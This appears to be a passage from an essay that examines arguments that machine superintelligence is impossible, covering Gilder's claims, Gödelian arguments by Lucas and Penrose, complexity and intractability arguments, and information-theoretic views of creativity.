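Machines still need much more energy than people for many other tasks, but this does not make those tasks impossible for them. An airliner burns far more energy than a goose and still crosses the Atlantic. Inefficiency does make a machine more expensive to run. A machine that used ten thousand times the power of a 13-watt brain would draw 130 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $310 a day, which is less than a hospital pays a surgeon. At a million times the power of a brain, the bill would be about $31,000 a day, and few employers would want the machine unless it could do something that no person could.

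Energy might therefore determine how many such machines people build, or how soon. This supports a claim that superintelligence is distant or rare, but not that it is impossible. Gilder also exaggerates the gap by comparing an entire data centre with one brain. A data centre can serve many users at once, so the fair comparison is between the energy each uses for the same task.

### Six assumptions in Gaming AI

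Gilder returned to the subject in *Gaming AI* (2020), a 56-page book in which he attributes six assumptions to people who expect machines to match human minds or merge with them. Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute website, quotes these assumptions in three articles. *The Brain Is Not a Computer* covers the first two, *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn’t Follow Our Rules* the next two, and *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans* the last two.

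- The modelling assumption is that a computer can reproduce a brain deterministically.
- The big data assumption is that a larger set of data is always better, with no diminishing returns.
- The binary reality assumption is that the symbols in a computer correspond reliably to things in the world, like a map that always matches the ground.
- The ergodicity assumption is that the same inputs always produce the same outputs in the world, as they do in a board game. (Mathematicians use the word differently, for systems whose average over a long time equals their average over all possible states.)
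- The locality assumption is that people respond only to physical forces acting directly on them, and never to things they remember or imagine.
- The digital time assumption is that time passes in separate steps, like the ticks of a computer's clock.

According to a review from the Independent Institute, a Californian think tank, Gilder argues that no silicon mind is possible if even one of these assumptions is false. But proponents do not need most of them. Researchers who scale up language models routinely measure diminishing returns and plan for each further gain to cost more than the last. A machine can act well in a world that is not predictable. In 2017 a program beat leading poker professionals, although the cards were random and it could not see its opponents' hands. Time does not have to come in steps either, because discrete samples can represent a continuous signal well enough,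 as when a compact disc stores music as 44,100 samples a second and listeners still hear the instruments.

A materialist can defend the locality assumption, which sounds absurd because people act on memories and plans, by saying that a memory is itself a physical state of the brain. Similarly, someone may go to the dentist next Tuesday because they read a note in their diary, and there is nothing mysterious about how ink on a page can concern a future appointment.

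Gilder has better evidence on brain modelling. Researchers took ten years to map the nervous system of a roundworm, which has about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections. Anthony Stretton, who had studied such worms for four decades, told him that the map did not explain how the worm's brain works. Gilder estimates that a similar map of a human brain would fill a zettabyte (10^21 bytes), about as much data as the whole internet held when he says the "zettabyte era" began. This is a good reason to expect brain emulation to take a long time, but it has little bearing on other routes to AI.

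The gap between symbols and things is also real. Mind Matters gives the example of a car whose automatic driving system apparently mistook a truck for an overpass and tried to drive beneath it. Gilder explains the gap with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea that a sign refers to an object only through an "interpretant" that connects the two. In Gilder's view, computers have signs but no interpretant. The Independent Institute's reviewer applies this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, saying the arrangement of the stones means nothing to it. But AlphaGo beat the world's best players. If it lacked an interpretant, then a machine can do at least some difficult intellectual work without one, and Gilder needs a further argument for why other kinds of work should be different.

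### How reviewers responded

Gilder's argument against machine minds failed to persuade even some readers who liked his book. Walker admires its account of the internet's faults and shares its hopes for blockchain, but calls its view of the mind "superstitious nonsense". He regards a brain as an arrangement of quarks and electrons that processes information. He says that if quantum mechanics turned out to matter to thought, people would have to wait for better quantum computers. Kling enjoyed the book and recommends it, though he doubts that blockchain will solve the problems it describes. He allows that human intelligence may have elements that computers can't emulate, but he doesn't say that Gilder has shown this.

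Gerard is far more hostile. He writes that Gödel, Turing and Shannon proved nothing like what Gilder attributes to them, and that Gilder presents religious beliefs as mathematical results. He also says that the book fails to distinguish today's statistical software from a hypothetical machine with general human abilities. That criticism is useful whatever one thinks of Gilder's religion, because a limit on the size of data centres would be a problem for Google's current products but not for every possible machine. Gerard's best point is that Gilder never produces a valid proof. He is less convincing when he attributes Gilder's argument to his creationism, since a creationist can produce a valid proof.

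The Independent Institute's review of *Gaming AI* is the most sympathetic of these reviews, at least on machine minds. Gilder is a founding member of the institute's board of advisors, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Cannot Think but It Can Transform the Economy*. The reviewer finds the arguments generally sound but complains that Gilder raises deep ideas in one sentence and drops them in the next, so that "the nail is rarely driven home". For example, Gilder asserts that computers lack creativity in the sense used by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but doesn't explain why they must.

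The reviewer concludes that the dispute depends on whether materialism is true. If human minds are wholly the product of material forces, AGI is possible, even if the obstacles Gilder describes put it out of reach for now. If they are not, AGI is impossible in principle. The first claim is a large concession from a sympathetic reviewer, because it means that none of the points about power, data or computer design can establish impossibility. The second claim needs a further premise, that no machine could match what an immaterial mind enables people to do, and Chalmers doubts that.

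### The forecasts, and what Gilder says now

Gilder's forecast that Google will be swept away "in our time" gives no date, so it has not strictly failed. But the company was worth about $870 billion when Gilder spoke to Robinson in 2018, and its parent, Alphabet, passed $3 trillion in September 2025. The era of large data centres also did not end on the schedule that Gilder drew from Bell's law. In July 2026 the technology site SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, much of it for AI infrastructure.

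Blockchain has done much less than Gilder expected. In a 2018 interview, he said that initial coin offerings, in which new companies raised money by selling digital tokens, had "pretty much solved" the shortage of companies joining the stock market. Gerard reports that the market for these offerings collapsed after American regulators took action against frauds. He adds that as of 2022 the blockchain industry employed about 18,000 software developers, or 0.07% of the world total. Blockstack, one of the firms Gilder admired, changed its name to Stacks and became the platform for MiamiCoin, a city currency whose price collapsed within months. Bitcoin has been a good investment, rising from about $7,000 at the time of the interview to more than $100,000 in December 2024. But Gilder forecast that blockchain would rebuild the internet, and most people still log in with passwords and look at advertisements.

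His more recent hopes are for hardware. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Microchip Era Is About to End*, Gilder (2025) argued that chips are approaching a physical limit. The machines that print circuits on silicon cannot make a single chip much larger than 800 square millimetres, so AI companies have to join vast numbers of chips together and spend ever more effort moving data between them. Wafer-scale computing avoids this by using a whole disc of silicon, about 12 inches across, as one processor. The Californian company Cerebras already sells such a processor, with about four trillion transistors. Gilder wrote that the company had reduced a data centre to a small box by stacking 16 of them.

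His own figures do not support this. Sixteen wafers have 64 trillion transistors, and one of Nvidia's latest chips has up to 208 billion, so the box has as many transistors as about 300 of those chips. Colossus 2, which he describes as the world's supreme data centre, has an estimated one million chips. Wafers may well have other advantages, such as much faster access to memory. They are older than his article implies. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, replied that they already exist and have been in development for some time. Later that month Gilder predicted that wafer-scale computing would have the same effect on the economy as the smartphone. If he is right, AI will need less power and space, and his argument from the brain's 12 watts will become even weaker.

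Gilder's view of machines has changed more than his view of machine minds. Mind Matters' *George Gilder* (2025) reports that, at the same event, he said that creativity is measured by surprise and that AI "is going to produce all sorts of surprising outcomes". In 2018 he had said that a surprise from a machine was bad news. The two statements are consistent if the surprises come from people who use AI as a tool. He probably meant this, since he also said that AI enhances human beings and does not usurp them. But he would then need a way to tell whether a surprising result came from the user or the machine.

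Gilder (2026) repeats the older position in *Freedom and the Future*, a book review from summer 2026. He writes that no advance in physics, chemistry or biology has given "the slightest insight" into the sources of consciousness or the nature of intelligence. He still complains of a "materialist superstition", though he now uses the phrase for the belief that resources are finite and running out. He also cites results from ARC, a test of how well a system solves unfamiliar puzzles, which he takes from the book under review, by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Between 2019 and 2024, he writes, language models grew ten thousandfold while their scores stayed close to zero. By July 2026 the foundation that runs ARC had verified scores on the test's original version of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A claim of impossibility in principle does not depend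 on test scores, but the later scores are evidence against it if the earlier ones were evidence for it.

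## Does mathematics rule it out? Gödel's theorem, complex systems and intractable learning

Gilder says that Gödel and Turing proved machine minds impossible, but he never sets out a proof. Lucas and later Penrose did, both starting from Gödel's theorem. Two more recent arguments start from other mathematics, one about complex systems such as the brain and the other about how hard it is to learn human behaviour from examples. Neither requires an immaterial mind, so a materialist can't dismiss them as easily as Gilder's.

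### What Gödel proved

In 1931 Gödel published what is now called the first incompleteness theorem. Suppose that a formal system, F, meets these conditions:

1. F is consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
2. A computer program could list F's axioms and check its proofs.
3. F contains a modest amount of arithmetic about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

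Then there is a statement about whole numbers that F can neither prove nor disprove. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) credits the logician J. B. Rosser with this version, because Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency.

All the conditions are necessary. An inconsistent system is complete, because by the ordinary rules of logic it proves every statement. A system that took every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would also be complete, but no program could list its axioms. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, but it contains too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

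Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He could then construct a statement, G(F), that amounts to "F has no proof of G(F)". Suppose F did prove G(F). Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and F contains enough arithmetic to do it, so F could also prove that a proof of G(F) exists. F would then prove both G(F) and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G(F), which is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

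His second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, follows from the first. As the logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a review of Penrose's 1994 book, ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that F is consistent if and only if G(F) is true.

According to Gilder, Gödel showed that every logical system depends on propositions it cannot prove. Those propositions are the system's axioms, and mathematicians knew about them in Euclid's day. Gödel's theorem concerns statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove, and it does not apply to every logical system.

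### Lucas's argument and its missing premise

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas imagined a machine built to produce truths of arithmetic. It has a fixed stock of assumptions and operations, which someone could write down as the axioms and rules of a formal system. Everything the machine produces would then be a theorem of that system. If the system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence. Lucas argued that a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so her mind is not that machine.

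If an engineer adds the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat his argument. The same is true if the engineer adds a rule that supplies an infinite series of such sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas called his argument a scheme for refuting any claim that the mind is a particular machine.

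The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out the main problem to Lucas before the paper appeared. Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)", and the machine can prove that too, by the equivalence that Feferman describes. To assert G(F) itself, the person must also know that F is consistent, which the theorem does not establish. The logician Torkel Franzén made much the same point in *Gödel's Theorem* (2005), a book about misuses of the theorem, where he argued that people have no general ability to see that Gödel sentences are true.

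As an example of how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent, Koellner adds the Riemann hypothesis to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain test. If it were false, some number would fail, and the axioms could prove the failure. The enlarged system is therefore consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was when Koellner wrote. Lucas could answer that an idealised mind would be able to find out in principle. But his argument requires that such a mind could find out whether any formal system is consistent, and Koellner replies that this assumption already contains the conclusion.

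Lucas replied that people could hardly be inconsistent machines, because an inconsistent system proves everything and people do not believe everything. He thought their contradictions were mistakes, which they give up when they notice them. But a contradiction could lie so deep in someone's beliefs that she never notices it or draws anything from it. Lucas also pointed out that one can sometimes prove a system consistent from outside, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic. The outside assumptions then have to be consistent as well, and it is not clear how anyone could get outside the whole of her own reasoning. Feferman describes how logicians routinely show that one system is consistent if another, which they have better reason to trust, is consistent. This is useful, but the conclusion again depends on assuming that a system is consistent.

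Even someone sure of her own consistency might not be able to find her Gödel sentence. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that constructing one requires understanding the system thoroughly, and that the system behind human thought may be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him.

People also seem to have similar blind spots. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that they have a superior kind of mind.

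### Penrose's later version

Penrose, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on black holes, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). That version resembled Lucas's and met the same objections. *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a more ingenious one, which does not require anyone to examine a machine and find it consistent. Chalmers restated it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system, F, captures a mathematician's powers of reasoning.
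2. She knows that she is sound, meaning that her reasoning leads only to truths. Given the supposition, she knows that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But given the supposition, her reasoning is the reasoning of F′, so F′ can establish the sentence after all.
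6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

Chalmers thought the second step was the most vulnerable. He tried to show that believing oneself to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, the contradiction at the end of the argument counts against the mathematician's belief that she is sound, and she could still be a machine.

There are also more ordinary reasons to doubt that mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem is true, but the proof contained a mistake, which Percy Heawood found in 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that only the truths they regard as "unassailable" count. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose was far too vague about what makes a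 truth unassailable. Until 1890 many competent mathematicians would presumably have considered Kempe's theorem unassailable.

Feferman's criticism is especially useful because he shared Penrose's opinion of machines. He was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he wrote that the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen that view. He listed several technical errors in Penrose's book, including treating two different notions of soundness as one. He did not think these errors ruined the argument by themselves, since Penrose could have corrected them. His deeper objection was that a mathematician can accept G(F) without believing, as Penrose seemed to require, that F describes a realm of sets that exists independently of people.

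Feferman's own reason for doubting machines was that mathematicians do not find proofs by generating every possible proof until they find the right one. They use hunches, analogies and experience, and he thought machines could not share this kind of understanding. His description of mathematicians is fair, but a language model does not generate every possible proof either. It learns from examples which steps look promising. Whether it finds proofs is a separate question from whether it understands them.

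### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than either Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could solve, or both.

He supposes that some machine produces exactly the statements that human minds could in principle prove. If people can prove only truths, the machine produces only truths, so it is consistent. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a truth that it cannot produce. People cannot prove that truth either, because the machine produces everything they can prove.

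Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he could prove it. He also thought that both possibilities were "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy", which Gilder might find encouraging. But for unsolvable problems, his reason was that mathematical objects would have to exist independently of people. Some materialists may dislike that conclusion, but it would not prevent anyone from building a machine that thinks.

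Koellner shows that Gödel was right to stop where he did. He sets out explicit axioms for truth, for what a formal system can prove, and for what an idealised human mind can prove. This mind knows every truth of elementary logic, most of which have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner grants this to help Lucas, because it should be easier to show that no machine can match a more powerful mind. The logician William Reinhardt rigorously derived Gödel's either-or conclusion from these axioms. But Reinhardt also proved that the axioms are compatible with the idealised mind being a machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that they are compatible with its knowing that it is a machine. The axioms rule out only its knowing which machine it is. In the same way, a teacher can know that one of her pupils broke a window without knowing which one.

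This result damages Lucas's case more than a mistake in his reasoning would, because it shows that no argument from the same assumptions could reach his conclusion. His defenders would have to add an assumption, and Koellner finds it hard to see what that could be.

Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would not matter much for superintelligence. Lucas claimed only that the mind is "one respect better" than any given machine, because it can recognise the machine's Gödel sentence. That ability is of little use in designing a vaccine or planning a takeover bid. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform people in virtually all domains, and a machine could do that even if people remained better at recognising its Gödel sentence. Turing had remarked in 1950 that a person who catches out one machine in this way has not triumphed over all machines at once, and that another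 machine might be cleverer than she is.

Penrose has a stronger reply. He thinks Gödel's theorem reveals a general human capacity for understanding that scientists use all the time and no computer program could have. If that were true, computers should do badly wherever understanding matters. But this is a prediction about performance, so it has to be weighed against the evidence of what computers do. Penrose traces the capacity to quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, and critics doubt that such effects could survive in anything as warm as a brain.

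### Turing's oracle

Lucas's argument requires that people be able to tell whether any given formal system is consistent, and Koellner points out that this ability would make them oracles of a kind.

The term comes from Turing's paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He had already proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. In the 1939 paper, he studied what happens when a logician starts with a formal system, adds the statement that it is consistent, then adds the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. According to Feferman, Turing showed that this process, continued far enough into the infinite, yields every truth of the simple kind that includes Gödel sentences. But no mechanical procedure can set out all the stages in advance.

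In the same paper Turing imagined a machine that could pause at certain steps, put a question to an "oracle" and receive the correct answer, even if no program could work it out. He did not explain how the oracle worked, except to say that it could not be a machine. He then showed that machines with an oracle cannot solve their own version of the halting problem. Mathematicians still use oracles to rank unsolvable problems by difficulty.

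An ordinary computer has no oracle and does not need one. Gilder's programmer supplies instructions before the program runs, whereas Turing's oracle supplies answers during the run that no program could compute. She would be an oracle in Turing's sense only if she could solve problems that no program can solve, and Lucas and Penrose failed to prove that people can do this. The supplier of a program also doesn't have to be a person, since compilers have been writing machine code since the 1950s.

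### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, a German AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, offer a different mathematical argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They hold that human intelligence is a capacity of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system that nobody can model mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. Because computers can run only mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer will ever equal human intelligence.

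Astronomers predict an eclipse by solving equations for the sun, the earth and the moon. Nobody can write down and solve such equations for billions of neurons whose connections change as they work. The alternative is to sample a system's behaviour and fit a statistical model to the samples, as machine learning does. This works well if the samples come from a stable distribution, in which each outcome keeps the same probability. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a brain has no stable distribution to sample, because each experience changes it and a conversation can take a turn that no earlier conversation took.

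They also say that complex systems are not ergodic. In mathematics, a system is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many copies of the system. Dice are ergodic, because one die thrown 6,000 times and 6,000 dice thrown once both average close to 3.5. A gambler's wealth may not be ergodic. Suppose a coin toss increases her money by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Over a large crowd of gamblers, the average gain is 5% a round. But one gambler who keeps playing will typically get about as many heads as tails, and each pair multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round. If people resemble the gambler more than the dice, data about many people may be a poor guide to what one person will do over time.

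The difficulty helps to explain why nobody has emulated a human brain, but it doesn't make doing so logically impossible. Turing's result on halting programs follows from the definition of a program, so no future discovery will overturn it. Landgrebe and Smith call their conclusion mathematical, but they rest much of it on the failure of known modelling methods, and people may invent better ones. A model can also be useful without being exact. Forecasters predict the weather well a few days ahead, even though it is a chaotic system that never repeats itself.

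A more serious problem is the assumption that a machine has to model the brain to match it. Engineers built aeroplanes without modelling a pigeon's flight muscles, and AlphaGo defeated Go champions without a model of their brains. If there are other ways to be intelligent, the brain's complexity is an obstacle only to machines that model it. To close this gap in their argument, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that some intellectual abilities require a system that works as a brain does.

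Language was supposed to be one. The first edition, published a few months before ChatGPT came out, has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. In a 2025 experiment, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is too short to show mastery, but the result does show that a statistical model of text can get much further than the argument suggests.

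The second edition, published in 2025, keeps the thesis and extends it to language models. This can be consistent, since a language model learns from samples of people's writing rather than of their brains, and its fluency is therefore no evidence that anyone has modelled a brain. But if a machine can become fluent without a model of the brain, it is harder to argue that it would need one to become a good chemist.

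### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A third argument is that, even if thinking is a form of computation, nobody could find the right program. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues, including Guest and Adolfi, claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They call any system that companies build in the short run "at best" a decoy.

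A problem is intractable, roughly, if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size. If each extra item doubles the work, a problem with 100 items takes about 10^30 steps, and a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years. The theorem would therefore rule out human-level AI in practice, at least by the method it covers, but not in principle, because a machine with unlimited time could still solve an intractable problem.

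That method is learning from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She must find a program, within a given length limit, that behaves acceptably in new situations slightly more often than chance. If five of 100 possible behaviours are acceptable, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and her program has to do only a little better. Her learning method is also allowed to fail on some runs. These conditions seem so generous that, if the task is still intractable, real engineers would appear to have no hope.

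The proof shows that anyone who could do Ingenia's task could also solve a problem that computer scientists already believe is intractable. In that problem, each sample pairs a string of bits with one further bit. Either some short program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. If Ingenia had a learning method that worked on any data, she could run it on these samples and test the program it produced. If that program did noticeably better than a coin toss, she would know the bits were predictable. So if the older problem is intractable, no such learning method exists.

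The important words are "on any data". Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the article begins with samples of human behaviour but ends with samples from an arbitrary source. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from every possible source. Computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s, and it doesn't settle whether human behaviour is a difficult source or an easy one. School timetabling is also intractable in general, but a school with two teachers can do it in an afternoon.

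Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still works, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would even show that a program cannot learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Van Rooij stresses that the proof covers only data that an efficient program could generate. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is too weak to help, because it still allows data scrambled by a cryptographic function, which nobody could learn to predict, and there is no evidence that ordinary human behaviour resembles such data. People speak grammatically and play chess by the rules, and such regularities make behaviour easier to learn.

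Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. They could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to learn. But people use pen and paper for long calculations, and learning becomes easier if the training data includes their working. Every learning method also has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that learned to label photographs, for example, had a design that suits images. A repaired proof would have to show that no design suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim that such a design exists, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

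*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published his critique in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an argument from human origins. If people are physical, then a physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. Someone who thinks that no physical process could feasibly do this must believe either that an exponentially unlikely event took place or that P equals NP, which would make a large family of apparently intractable problems tractable. Most computer scientists reject the idea that P equals NP, but Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe than the unlikely event.

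His argument counters the view that human-level intelligence is intractable to produce by any route. It is less effective against the theorem itself, because evolution did not work by copying samples of human behaviour. It acted on a planet full of organisms over hundreds of millions of years. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept that evolution succeeded and still deny that a company can get the same result by training on text.

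### What a proof of impossibility would need

A proof that machines can never surpass people has to identify a limit that applies to every machine but not to people, since a shared limit gives people no advantage. The limit also has to concern something that matters in science, business or strategy.

Children are a problem for the two more recent arguments. A child learns to behave like a human largely from examples, and the people she learns from are the same unstable, unrepeatable systems that Landgrebe and Smith describe. If learning from such data were impossible, she could not do it either. The natural explanation is that evolution gave her a brain with an inductive bias well suited to the task. A sceptic would then have to prove that engineers cannot give a machine a bias that works as well.

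*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a theorem that may look like the missing limit. It shows that no AI system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. In the paper's terms, a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem that a human can provably solve.

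The proof adapts Gödel's method to the problem of checking whether a program always halts. It uses a new program that takes as input another program and a record of the AI system's reasoning about that program. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that the other program always halts, the new program runs the other program on the same input and then gives a different output from it. Otherwise the new program stops at once. Anyone who trusts the system can see that the new program always halts, because it only runs programs that the system has correctly approved. But the system can never reach that verdict itself. If it did, someone could feed the new program to itself along with the record of that verdict, and it would have to give an output different from its own.

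Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from AI in general. The people in the theorem succeed because they can assume that the system is accurate, which is the kind of assumption Putnam said Lucas had not justified. A second AI system that made the same assumption about the first could write the same short proof, and someone could then construct a program that the second system could not approve. The method would also work against an accurate and trusted mathematician if someone could write her reasoning as a program.

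## Can a machine create or understand? Surprise, determinism and consciousness

If Ada Lovelace was right that a machine originates nothing, a machine could apply existing science but never add to it, so it could hardly outperform people in virtually all domains.

Turing replied in 1950 that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency". He admitted that this was largely because he worked out what they would do too hastily, or not at all. But he thought the objection rested on an assumption common among philosophers and mathematicians, that knowing a fact means immediately knowing everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what it will do. In 1959 the engineer Arthur Samuel reported that a draughts program he had written could learn to play better than he did.

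Turing also doubted that people meet Lovelace's standard, since an idea that looks original may have grown out of something a teacher taught. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from the observer's own creative act and was no credit to the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from a person, a book or a machine.

### What Shannon measured

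Gilder gives surprise a more exact meaning, which he takes from Shannon. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon considered a source that sends one of several messages with known probabilities. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare message carries more than a common one. The entropy of the source, H, is the average over all its messages:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

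Coins make the simplest sources:

- A fair coin lands heads or tails with p = 0.5, and either result carries 1 bit. The entropy is therefore 1 bit per toss.
- If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails carries 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.
- A coin with two heads always lands heads. A certain result carries log₂(1) = 0 bits, so the entropy is 0.

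The fair coin is the most random of the three and has the highest entropy. So for a source, Shannon's formula implies the reverse of Gilder's claim that randomness takes information away.

He may have been thinking of noise, which destroys information about a message. If someone sends the results of fair coin tosses down a line that flips one in ten of them at random, the receiver is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each toss and so learns only 0.53 bits about it. But a program that composes by rolling dice is not transmitting an existing tune, and its dice make the output less predictable.

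High entropy doesn't make a message creative either. A page of random typing, with 26 letters and a space all equally likely, has about 4.75 bits per character. Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English has roughly one bit per letter for a reader who knows the preceding text. By this measure, a page of random typing contains more than four times as much information as a page of *Middlemarch*. Shannon had written in 1948 that the meaning of messages was "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

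Gilder is right that the output of a deterministic program has zero entropy for an observer who knows the program and its input and can do the calculation, but few observers can. For example, the billionth digit of π is fixed, yet someone who doesn't know it should give each of the ten digits an equal chance, and would gain 3.3 bits of information by learning it.

### Can a program put out more than went in?

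A better argument for Gilder's conclusion uses a measure that Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The algorithmic information in a piece of text, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "ha" and the first million digits of π both contain very little, because short programs can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it.

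For any program that runs to completion on some input:

K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + c

To see why, suppose you post a friend the shortest descriptions of the program and the input, with a note to run the program on the input. She can then produce the output, so the parcel is a description of the output, and the output's shortest description cannot be longer than the parcel. The constant, c, is the length of the note, which is the same for every program and input.

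If creating something means adding information, a deterministic program never creates anything, because all the information in its output came from its programmers or its input.

The theorem is true, but it places no useful limit on what a machine can discover. A language model's input includes a large part of everything people have published, and a machine that controls a telescope or a laboratory receives more data every second. Biologists also depend on outside information, such as what they see through a microscope, and we still consider them creative. A machine can also use a random bit generator, which raises the algorithmic information in its output without limit. But algorithmic information is a poor measure of creativity, because a long enough file of coin tosses contains more of it than *Hamlet*.

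The measure also excludes the time needed to find a result. A short program could list every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first that establishes the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude. The proof therefore contains hardly more algorithmic information than the axioms and the hypothesis itself, but the program would take longer than the lifetime of the stars to find it. Search is valuable because it finds such consequences soon enough for someone to use them. If the proof isn't creative because it was already implicit in the axioms, then neither is any human proof of a theorem.

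People probably face the same bound. A human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes. If a person's brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate, her ideas contain no more algorithmic information than her genome, her experience and chance supplied. Gilder can avoid this conclusion only by relying on his old premise that the mind is more than a physical system.

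### Robert Marks and the non-computable

In *Non-Computable You* (2022), Robert J. Marks, a computer engineer who directs the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, applies these ideas to people. He argues that computers run algorithms and that creativity, understanding and conscious experience are not algorithmic, so no computer will ever have them. He applied the argument to superintelligence in a conversation with Gilder that appears in Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* Superintelligence would need software that writes better software, which writes better software still, and Marks thinks this takes creativity that no AI can have.

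Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, but nobody has shown that people can either. Lucas likewise did not show that people can recognise every consistent formal system. Marks needs evidence that human creativity is non-computable in Turing's sense. The lack of a known algorithm for creativity is not enough, because nobody had written an algorithm for beating the world chess champion until the 1990s.

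He does offer a test, the Lovelace test, which the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed in 2001. Under it, a machine is creative only if it produces something, repeatably and not through a fault, that its designers cannot explain. Marks holds that no machine has passed, but the result depends on what counts as an explanation. Engineers can explain how they trained a language model, but they usually cannot trace why its billions of parameters produced one particular proof. A machine could never pass if a description of its training is explanation enough, but some machines have probably passed already if the explanation has to be detailed.

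Marks's other defence is that a search succeeds only because somebody has specified where to look. In 2009 he and William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, argued that any search that does better than chance uses information about its target. This is right, but very little information can be enough. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess, which define a win, but no human games. AlphaZero played against itself for a few hours and became stronger than the best chess program of the time.

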